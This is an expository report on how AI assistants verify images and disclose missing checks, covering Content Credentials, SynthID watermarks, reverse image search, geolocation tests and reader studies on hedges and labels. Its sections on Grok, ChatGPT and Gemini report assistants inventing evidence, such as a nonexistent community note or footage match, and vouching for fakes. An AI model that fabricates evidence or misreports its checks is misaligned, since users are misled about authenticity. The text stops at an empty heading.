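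Google's help page overstates what a missing watermark shows. It says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, the picture "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but it also says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI words this better, telling developers to treat a negative result as an absence of detected evidence, not as proof that a human made the picture or that OpenAI's tools didn't.

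### Results for the flooded street

The user in the flood example has only a screenshot, so a credential reader would almost certainly find nothing. If the user got the original file from whoever posted it, any of the first three results below could appear. The dates and companies are examples.

| Result | A correct sentence |
|---|---|
| Trusted record from a camera | "The file has a trusted record from a Pixel phone, dated Tuesday, and the picture matches it. The record can't show whether the phone photographed the street or an old picture on a screen." |
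| Trusted record from an AI generator | "The file has a trusted record from OpenAI that lists the picture as AI-generated." |
| Broken record | "The file has Content Credentials, but the picture no longer matches them, so I can't rely on them. Tampering can cause this, but so can an ordinary crop in some apps." |
| No record | "I found no Content Credentials, but a screenshot would have lost them anyway. The original file may still have them." |
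| Watermark found | "The picture has Google's AI watermark, so one of Google's tools probably made or edited at least part of it. I can't tell how much." |
| Watermark not found | "I found no watermark from Google's AI tools. I can't test for other companies' watermarks, and this test wouldn't reveal an old photograph." |
| No reader available | "I can't read Content Credentials or watermarks here, so I don't know whether the picture has any. Google's SynthID Detector site can test for four companies' watermarks." |

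The assistant should say whether a camera record is trusted or only valid. If it is only valid, the assistant could say, "The file has a signed record, but I can't confirm who signed it." If the GPS reading is the only evidence of where the picture was taken, the assistant should also mention that some phones leave that reading unprotected.

Assistants need to be most careful in how they describe a broken record. According to Google Cloud, any change made to a signed file in a program without C2PA support counts as tampering and makes validation fail. That happens whether the resident straightened the horizon in an old photo editor or a forger painted in the water. A broken record is therefore weak evidence that the flood didn't happen, though it is a good reason to ask for an earlier copy of the file.

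When an assistant reports a negative watermark test, it should also say that the image could be an old photograph. Even a perfect watermark detector can't reveal that a real photograph is old, and without this caveat the user may treat the result as a judgment on the image as a whole.

Two checks can also disagree. If someone used Horshack's method to sign an image from a Google generator, the file could have both a valid camera record and an AI watermark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) cites an argument that combining the two technologies can produce such contradictions. The assistant should then report both results, not just the one that looks more official, because the watermark may be the only sign that the camera record is false.

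Finally, the screenshot may show the small "cr" icon that apps display next to pictures with credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that anyone can paste that icon onto a picture. An assistant that sees the icon has therefore not checked a signature.

### Why an empty result is weak evidence

How much should a user conclude when an assistant looks for credentials and finds none? Suppose a picture is equally likely to be AI-made or a genuine photograph, generators attach records to 80 percent of AI-made pictures, cameras attach them to 10 percent of genuine photographs, and the retention rate is 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative.

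On these assumptions, 92 percent of AI-made pictures and 99 percent of genuine photographs arrive without a record. If the check finds no record, the chance that the picture is AI-made is 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.99), or about 48 percent, down from 50 percent before the check.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| AI-made pictures that get a record | Genuine photographs that get a record | Retention rate | Chance that a picture without a record is AI-made |
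|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 24% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 83% |

The first row covers screenshots. If no credentials can survive in a screenshot, a search will find none whether or not the picture is real. The user learns nothing from that result, so the search hardly counts as a check.

The last two rows have the same high retention rate but support opposite conclusions about a missing record. It suggests a genuine photograph when generators sign most of their pictures and cameras sign few. It suggests a fake when nearly all cameras sign and makers of fakes avoid doing so. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that marking would deter people from stripping records only if checkers treated a missing record as suspicious, which would require marks on genuine content too. That is still a long way off. C2PA asks whether people should distrust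 media without credentials, answers "Maybe", and adds that it does not want a two-tier system.

The weak point of watermark checks is coverage. Suppose that Google's tools make 20 percent of AI-generated pictures, and that a detector limited to Google's marks finds 99 percent of those. A negative result then lowers the chance that the flood picture is AI-made from 50 to about 45 percent. If the detector found only 90 percent of Google's pictures, the chance would still be about 45 percent. But if it covered companies that together made 70 percent of AI pictures, and found 99 percent of those, a negative result would lower the chance to about 23 percent. An assistant that reports a negative result should therefore name the companies whose marks it looked for, which matters far more to the user than the detector's exact accuracy.

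When a user shares an original file, an assistant that writes "I found no credentials" can lead them to the opposite conclusion from one that writes "I can't read credentials." Finding no credentials is usually weak evidence, though, and with a screenshot, a user who understands the limits will draw the same conclusion from either statement.

Suppose a neighbor emails the original file of the flood picture and says she took it this morning with the camera app on her Pixel 10. Before any check, the user thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is telling the truth. Her phone should have signed the picture, so assume that if her story is true, there is only a 2 percent chance that the file arrives without a record. Assume also that if her story is false, the file never has one. If an assistant that can read these records finds none, the chance that she is telling the truth falls to 0.9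 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1), or about 15 percent.

If an assistant that can't read Content Credentials wrote "no credentials found," a careful user would lower their estimate to the same 15 percent and suspect an honest neighbor of lying. If it wrote "I can't read Content Credentials here," the user's estimate would stay at 90 percent, and they could still check the file with a program that reads them.

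## Reverse image search and geolocation by chatbots

A screenshot of the flooded street has probably lost any signed record, so looking for earlier copies is the best remaining way to check whether the picture is old. An assistant that reports "I searched for this image" may have used either of two methods, one of which is much worse at finding copies.

### Matching the picture or searching for its description

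A reverse image search engine reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints in its index. Google's image search and TinEye build these fingerprints from colors, shapes, textures and patterns, according to Columbia Journalism Review. An image fingerprint, unlike a SHA-256 hash, has to stay nearly the same when somebody shrinks or compresses the picture.

In one simple method, a program shrinks the picture to a gray grid nine squares wide and eight high. It compares each square with its neighbor to the right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits. A compressed copy of the flood picture might differ from the original in three or four digits, while an unrelated picture should differ in about 32. If the program accepts up to ten differences, and the digits of unrelated pictures are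 random, it wrongly matches about one unrelated picture in 100 million. An index of ten billion pictures would return about a hundred false matches, so large search engines need more detailed fingerprints. They also have to handle cropping, which shifts every square in the grid.

Many chatbots search by words instead of by image. The model generates a description of the picture, such as "flooded street, brown water, submerged cars", and sends it to an ordinary search engine. Hundreds of floods fit that description. This is how a ChatGPT model confused the two damaged kitchens in the Tow Center's test.

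The difference matters most when the search finds nothing. In the earlier example, an empty result from an image search that finds 60 percent of old flood pictures raised the chance that the picture is new from 50 to 71 percent. An empty result from a search by description that finds only 5 percent of them would raise it to just 51 percent. "I found no earlier copies" would be true in both cases, but in the second it would give the user far too much confidence. A better sentence is "I searched for a description of the picture, not the picture itself, so I could easily have missed an older copy."

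A model working from a description of a picture can look for clues even when the picture is too new for earlier copies to exist. Most of the models in the Tow Center's test could read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact spot.

### Which assistants match images

Companies describe their image searches loosely, and it is hard to establish which assistants match pictures.

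| Assistant | How it searches with a picture |
|---|---|
| Google's AI Mode | Calls Google Lens, the company's visual search tool |
| ChatGPT | Accepts pictures in searches; sometimes returned pages containing the exact picture in 2025 |
| Copilot | Recognizes what the picture shows and can search for that |
| Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity | Seemed to search by description in 2025; whether they have since added image matching is unclear |

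The evidence of real image retrieval is clearest for AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. Google's *Ask a Techspert* describes a "library" of billions of web results that AI Mode draws on. But in its example, a user likes an outfit and AI Mode looks up the hat, shoes and jacket at the same time. A tool that finds similar jackets doesn't necessarily look for earlier copies of the same photograph, and only those copies would help date the flood picture.

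ChatGPT's search lets people look things up with uploaded images, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT search with smarter answers and image search*. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, but it doesn't mention matching pictures. Tom's Guide's *You can reverse image search using ChatGPT* tells readers to select Web Search and presents the result as a reverse image search. People who follow that advice could reasonably believe they have checked for older copies of a picture.

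Microsoft's *Search by image with AI* (2026) contrasts traditional reverse image search, which matches pictures to similar ones online, with Copilot's method of recognizing objects and context. It recommends Copilot for "fact-checking photos", although the traditional method is often better for that.

A real match can also mislead, because a search engine returns copies of a picture with whatever captions people have given them, and a widely shared false caption can look like confirmation. In 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact used Google Lens to search for screenshots from misleading videos, which supposedly showed events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The AI summaries above the results repeatedly gave false information. The oldest copy is usually better evidence than the most common caption, so an assistant that has found copies should give the date of the earliest.

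### From clues to a location

Finding where somebody took a picture is a different task, and models are much better at it. People start with clues that narrow the possibilities. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion of the geography game GeoGuessr, located a country road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus pointed to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu chose Galicia and was right.

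A place found this way is still a hypothesis. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, whom Willison (2025) quotes, compared AI geolocation to an electric whisk, which is quicker than a hand whisk, but "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff at the end". To confirm the place, a verifier checks a map or street-level photographs for the same features in the same arrangement. Suppose the shop sign in the flood picture belongs to a chain with forty branches, of which one in five faces a bus stop and one in ten stands next to a church. If those features are independent, on average about 0.8 of the 39 wrong branches will have both by chance, so a branch that fits may well be the wrong one. If the picture also shows a balcony of a kind found near one branch in ten, the average falls to 0.08.

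Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025, giving 20 models 25 of its own holiday photographs. The pictures came from every continent, and some had no recognizable features. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that Google Lens was the control and a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat it. The best model was o4-mini-high.

Two months later Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models, leaving out five photographs it had since published. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that AI Mode now came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the older model it had replaced. In one case, GPT-5's Thinking mode placed a city street in the wrong country, whereas o4-mini-high had named the street. Most of the models made something up at least once.

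Scores ran from 0 for no attempt to identify the location to 10 for an accurate and specific answer, so a model that declined to guess could not outscore one that guessed wrongly. That is reasonable for investigators who want leads, but a high score doesn't show that a model declines to guess when it should.

One photograph showed a beach hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, with a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes. Most of the older models recognized the Netherlands, but many chose Scheveningen, another seaside town, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk, while GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose a beach in France. For the models that chose Scheveningen, a useful disclosure would have been "The wheel suggests Scheveningen, but I haven't compared its position with a map." A user who then checked a map would have seen the pier and rejected the answer.

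Models have since come close to expert players. James Hays and colleagues at Georgia Tech gave GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models the same pictures as a team that included Casapu. The best model reached 90 percent accuracy, against 96 percent for the team. The models' explanations were much poorer. Some were vague, and others included details that experts found weren't in the pictures. Hays believes the models recognize a place all at once, for many reasons, and then look for evidence to support their answer. An assistant's answer may therefore be more reliable than its explanation of how it reached that answer.

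Models with high average accuracy also do poorly on some kinds of images. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they did better in North America and Western Europe than in underrepresented regions, and that success depended largely on features such as urban settings and identifiable landmarks. The 25 models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) performed poorly on generic street-level images. An ordinary flooded street in a little-photographed town is among the hardest images to locate, and the user can't tell that from a confident answer.

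A model can sometimes identify a place without a specialist tool. In a trial described in heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, o4-mini immediately recognized a striking landscape of mountains and a lake, although it had some trouble with the exact coordinates. If a user only wants to know which lake is in a holiday photograph, saying "I ran no image search" would be nearly useless, because the user can look up the lake and compare. But somebody might navigate by the coordinates, so the assistant should mention that it hasn't checked them on a map.

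A correct location does not establish when a photograph was taken. Most models in the Tow Center's test correctly placed a photograph of Pope Leo in the Vatican, but mistook him for one of his predecessors and so got the date wrong.

### Real events and false pictures

Word searches can mislead an assistant when a false picture illustrates a real event. The assistant finds confirmation of the event and treats it as confirmation of the picture.

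On September 24, 2026, President Trump hosted a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Somebody altered a genuine Getty Images photograph of the dinner to show Elon Musk balancing silverware on his finger at the table, and the altered picture soon circulated. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked Grok about it several times. Grok replied that it was "sure it's real" and that the people, clothing, room and moment "all line up with the documented event". Those details matched because they came from the original photograph.

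Given the evidence it stated, Grok could truthfully have said, "The details fit reports of the dinner, but I haven't compared this picture with the press photographs." That would probably have helped a great deal, because the original was widely available. The comparison has to be careful, though. Most of the scene is the same in both pictures, so an image search could well match the altered one to the original, and an assistant that reported only "I found this photograph at Getty Images" would have made the fake look authentic.

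Copilot told Novak that there wasn't enough evidence to decide. This is a sensible answer from an assistant that hasn't found the original, and it would be useful if the assistant added that it hadn't compared the image with the original. ChatGPT and Gemini both recognized the fake. Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that seemed to have fused together. Users could check this detail themselves, so they had less need to hear about missing checks.

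Full Fact found the same pattern in a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in five months, but Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so this isn't an error rate. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair flight, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of the cabin window as genuine. Grok also accepted an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances after an arson attack in London.

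All the models that had been wrong about the cabin window corrected themselves once Full Fact's article appeared. A disclosure would have been most valuable before then, when there was no article for a word search to find: "I can confirm the incident, but I've found nothing that shows where this picture came from." Some other errors persisted after publication. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept calling genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

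OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method, which reached the models through the programming interfaces meant for developers. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the picture or video files. A model that gets a link may never receive the picture. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. Answers that far off suggest that the models hadn't opened the image and were guessing. If so, the most useful disclosure would have been "I couldn't open the picture in this post", because the user could have fixed the problem by uploading the file.

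The objection doesn't excuse the answers. ChatGPT told Full Fact that a video of a fire in Glasgow "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024". Whether or not it had opened the video, it reported a match that did not exist. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the result can't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

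Assistants can also fail to recognize pictures from their own makers' generators. The news agency AFP reported in late 2025 that people in the Philippines had asked Google's AI Mode about a viral picture of a politician in a corruption scandal. AI Mode called the picture authentic, although its creator had made it with Google's image generator. A chatbot has no memory of the pictures a generator made for other people, so it can recognize them reliably only by a watermark or some other record. A statement that AI Mode had not tested the picture for Google's watermark would have directed users to the check most likely to settle the matter.

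### What Grok left out of its World Cup answers

In the largest of these tests, an audit by Maldita.es and the University of Jaén, Grok judged nearly all written claims correctly but only about half of the images and videos. The researchers collected 766 queries about 46 viral items between June 13 and July 20, 2026. They asked Grok 278 times whether an item was real and 278 times for its source, and added 210 exchanges between Grok and other users.

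In 81 of its 127 wrong or partly right answers, Grok missed digital manipulation or AI generation. Most of the items were false or misleading, so the figures don't measure Grok's accuracy on everything people ask it. An assistant that tends to accept pictures as real will do worse on a collection of fakes than on ordinary photographs.

Grok's verdicts were also inconsistent. Of the 38 items that drew more than one answer, 16 received directly contradictory verdicts, according to Laboratorio de Periodismo Luca de Tena's *Grok falla en la mitad de las verificaciones de imágenes y vídeos* (2026). In less than six hours, before any fact-check had appeared, Grok accepted doctored photographs of the French footballer Kylian Mbappé as real three times, then recognized the editing, then accepted them again. It also diagnosed a skin condition and recommended products for it. If Grok was judging by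 appearance alone, it could truthfully have added "I haven't compared this with other photographs of him" to every verdict. That would also have pointed users to a comparison that anyone can make for someone so famous.

In 37 answers about images or videos, Grok warned that synthetic content is hard to identify but still gave a verdict. Of these answers, 23 (62 percent) were wrong or only partly right, compared with 101 of its 208 other answers about images and videos (49 percent). With so few warnings, the gap could be chance, or Grok may have added them to harder images and videos. Readers couldn't tell from such a general warning which checks Grok had not performed.

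In another case, Grok dismissed a genuine video of a Barcelona tower lit up with the Spanish flag. It cited a community note, a correction written by X users, but the post had no such note. Disclosing missing checks could not have fixed this answer, and such disclosures aren't worth reading while Grok invents evidence.

Readers could seldom check Grok's evidence. Only 3 of the 358 answers linked to the specific document that supported them, and Grok replied to only 41 of the 278 follow-up requests for a source. A user on X who wants to know what Grok checked will therefore usually have to learn it from the first answer.

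## How readers respond to statements about checking

A disclosure is useful only if readers understand it and act on it. No published experiment seems to have tested a sentence like "I couldn't search for earlier copies of this picture." But researchers have tested hedges, links to sources, displays of a model's reasoning, and labels on pictures. These are similar enough to suggest how readers would respond to a disclosure and how it could fail.

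### Hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group got no AI answers. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of some answers, chosen at random.

| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
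|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the phrase "I'm not sure, but" had a statistically significant effect on either measure. It raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, apparently because people accepted fewer wrong answers. People who saw no AI answers still did slightly better, and 93 percent of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19 percent of those who saw plain AI answers. Many readers evidently relied on the assistant's answer instead of checking it.

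The experiment tested only statements of confidence, but readers also drew conclusions about the system's process. Of the 186 people in the two hedged groups, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found nothing or had found conflicting answers. They were wrong, because the hedges were random. This supports the earlier worry that "probably" lets readers imagine checks with mixed results. A few readers were more cynical and thought the system was avoiding liability.

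Small changes in a hedge can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52 percent of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 percent of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", and 4 percent of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between the first two phrases is less certain than the difference between either of them and the third. The study tested only expressions of confidence, not statements about checking.

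Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.6). The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long account of an assistant's checks might have the same effect, even if the assistant admits at the end that it did not perform the most important one.

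The explanations also varied in how sure they sounded. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates improved noticeably, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A reader who learns that the flood picture is doubtful is in the same position unless the assistant also mentions a check they can make.

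### Sources, explanations and visible reasoning

Links to sources show part of what an assistant did. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations on 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model.

| What came with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
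|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen surprising facts that most people guess wrongly. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires, although people clicked on a source in only about a quarter of cases.

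Some participants treated missing sources as a reason to doubt the answer. One called them "a red flag", and 29 said they had gone against the model's answer when it gave no sources. These readers could notice that sources were missing because half of the answers they saw had them. Someone who has never seen an assistant report a reverse image search has no such comparison to help them notice when that report is missing.

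The experiment also suggests that readers are less likely to ask about what is missing from an answer, such as what the assistant checked, when the answer looks better supported. When a correct answer came without sources or an explanation, 71 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question. That fell to 34 percent when the answer came with sources, and to 13 percent when it came with sources and an explanation.

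Links can also increase trust among readers who don't open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may already have been suspicious.

Many assistants now display some of their reasoning, or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied the effect on 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and half of the answers were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

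| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only in part, because the full reasoning mostly raised acceptance of right answers. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The result for arguments on both sides is more encouraging for disclosure, because a sentence about a missing check also gives readers a reason to doubt the answer right next to it.

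*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI answers against a document. People relied on the answers more and missed more errors when they were given a model's explanation, but relied on them less and tended to reject too many when they were given passages retrieved from the document.

*PaperTrail* (2026) may be the design closest to process disclosure. It is an interface that shows the evidence for an AI's answers about research papers, claim by claim. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but their reliance on the model's answers did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change, and time pressure kept several of them from editing much. Still, the result is a reason not to treat lower trust as proof that readers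 will behave more carefully.

### Displayed effort and verification badges

People value a service more when they can see the work behind it, an effect Buell and Norton described in 2011 as the labor illusion. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) summarizes their experiments as showing that the effect came from the display of work rather than the amount of work. Longer waits with the same display did not strengthen the effect.

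AI answers show similar effects. *Worth the Wait?* found that people judged the same wording differently depending on how it appeared on screen. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), the length of a delay changed how thoughtful and useful answers from the same model seemed to people. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) took a chatbot's visible "thinking" as a sign of effort. When the chatbot presented itself as an expert, they said they trusted it more and were more willing to accept its suggestions.

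Just having the option to check can reassure people. In a small interview study, *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), designers trusted a tool more because it offered buttons for sources, double-checking and comparison. One said their trust increased because the comparison was still available if the double check returned no result.

These results add to earlier doubts about panels that list an assistant's searches, because a long list might make readers more confident even if the decisive search is missing. None of these experiments tested such a list. Until somebody does, it seems safer for a panel to show the missing search as prominently as the completed ones.

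In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students used AI-written study materials labelled as verified by an expert. They trusted the person who had done the checking, a tutor they knew, rather than the model. The paper warns that such a label can keep reassuring students after the checking has become cursory. It recommends a record of who checked what and when, which an assistant's "verified" badge would also need.

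### Readers shown Content Credentials

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed provenance records to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again with a record attached to each picture or video. In about half of the feeds, some records were labelled "incomplete", meaning that somebody had edited the file without updating its record, or "invalid", meaning that somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately did not explain these labels. The table shows how much trust changed, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the feeds that mixed ordinary, incomplete and invalid records.

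| State of the record | Posts with a true claim | Posts with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

"Incomplete" is the closest thing in the experiment to a notice about a missing check, because it reports a gap in the evidence rather than a fault in the picture. But readers who saw it lowered their trust in true posts almost as much as in false ones. An assistant that writes only "provenance incomplete" could also lower readers' trust in an honest neighbor's picture of a flood.

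The comments suggest that readers confused the record with the picture. One participant couldn't tell whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed a check or that the check had gone wrong. Another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Yet participants rated their own understanding of the display at an average of 4.11 out of 5, so asking readers whether they understand a notice is a poor way to test the notice.

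Each flawed state appeared on only two posts, so the averages partly reflect those posts. For one of the two incomplete posts, the label had no detectable effect compared with a normal label. More specific information worked better. When the record showed that someone had combined several pictures into one, and included the originals, belief in the false claims about them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

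### When only some answers carry a warning

A warning on one item can change how people see the items next to it. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. Readers who see warnings on some false headlines may conclude that someone has checked the rest. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

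Labels on pictures can have the same effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabeled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labeled ones. People would therefore be more likely to believe a false claim illustrated with an old photograph of a real flood, since the photograph is human-made and would carry no AI label. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, people trusted normal records 0.08 points more in feeds that also contained flawed records, a real but small difference.

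If an assistant sometimes discloses a missing check, readers may take its silence to mean that it made every check. That inference can be reasonable. Suppose an important check is missing from 40 of 100 answers about pictures, and the assistant discloses this in 30 of them. Of the 70 answers without a disclosure, 10 lack the check, or 14 percent. Readers are right to trust those 70 more than answers from an assistant that never discloses missing checks.

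If the assistant discloses only 10 of the 40 gaps, however, 30 of the 90 answers without a disclosure also lack the check. Suppose each disclosure prevents a reader's mistake half the time, so the 10 disclosures prevent five mistakes. If readers' added trust in answers without a disclosure causes one extra mistake for every six undisclosed gaps, the five extra mistakes cancel the benefit. The shift that Feng and colleagues measured suggests the loss would usually be smaller, but an assistant that discloses inconsistently could still do harm.

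When an assistant mentions only material gaps, its silence means that it knows of no material gap, not that it made every check. Most readers probably won't draw this distinction, so the developer has to make sure that the gaps the assistant leaves out are unimportant.

False disclosures also have a downside. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, some participants said they would lose trust in the labels even if mistakes were rare. An assistant that often says it did not run a search when it did could lose readers' attention in the same way.

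### Wording, placement and frequency

The evidence on wording favors naming the check and explaining what it could show. Readers misread both a general hedge and the bare word "incomplete". They are also poor at working out which check matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, someone told only "please verify this" about the flood picture could spend an hour reading weather reports instead of doing the check that matters.

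More detail does not always lead readers to check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how finely an AI's answers marked uncertainty and recorded whether readers opened links or ran their own searches. When the mark applied to the whole answer, readers checked correct answers less than wrong ones, which is a sensible use of their time. When the marks applied to relations between facts, one reader saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to have summarized everything important. This study, too, tested expressions of confidence, but a detailed list of completed checks could have a similar effect.

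According to Feng and colleagues' summary, earlier research favors notices that appear immediately, next to the content, and state exactly what the problem is. A sentence at the start of an answer meets these conditions better than a banner, because a banner can't name the check missing from a particular answer. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" worked at the start of an answer, though nobody seems to have compared this with putting it at the end.

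People notice a short message before a chat. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8 percent of people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI remembered it. Of those who saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them, 79.1 percent remembered it, and the notice made the chatbot less persuasive. But 29.5 percent of people who saw no label also said they remembered one, so a company can't show that a disclosure works just by asking users whether they recall it.

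Readers may also notice a warning without changing their minds. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning of this changed how they saw the chatbot, but did not change its effect on their belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. People may be especially reluctant to discount advice that flatters them, so a warning about a stranger's flood picture might work better.

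A disclaimer that appears with every answer also doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates. It compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. According to Palod and colleagues, such interventions reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which means that people became more skeptical without getting better at choosing what to doubt.

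Repetition probably makes matters worse. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings inside chatbots, cites research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings, an effect called habituation. It recommends putting the most consequential concerns first and limiting redundant warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that readers also take a repeated disclaimer as a sign of candor and trust the assistant more.

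These findings support disclosing a missing check only when it matters, but they don't show how often is too often. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, and somebody who asks an assistant about pictures every day for a year may respond differently.

### Fewer medical disclaimers

AI models have dropped many of their standard disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, submitting each one three times. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional as disclaimers, but not advice to see a doctor.

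Such statements appeared in 26.3 percent of answers to written questions in 2022 and in 0.97 percent in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate kept falling after that, from 12.4 percent in 2023 to 7.5 percent in 2024.

The reported share of answers about images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but the second figure looks too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in 26 to 69 percent of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10 percent. The share therefore probably fell by closer to half than 95 percent.

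Models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a safety concern, since even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. The loss may matter less if patients had already stopped reading the disclaimers, but the study didn't test readers. It also counted only statements about what the model is, such as "I'm not a doctor", which are true however carefully the model has examined an X-ray. A statement about what the model didn't check, such as "I haven't compared this with your earlier X-rays", would let the patient know what to bring to an appointment.

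Nobody outside the companies can tell why the disclaimers disappeared, but the decline shows that a new version of a model can add cautions less often than the previous one. A developer that wants its assistant to say which checks it could not perform will have to test for this with every new model.

### Penalties for candor

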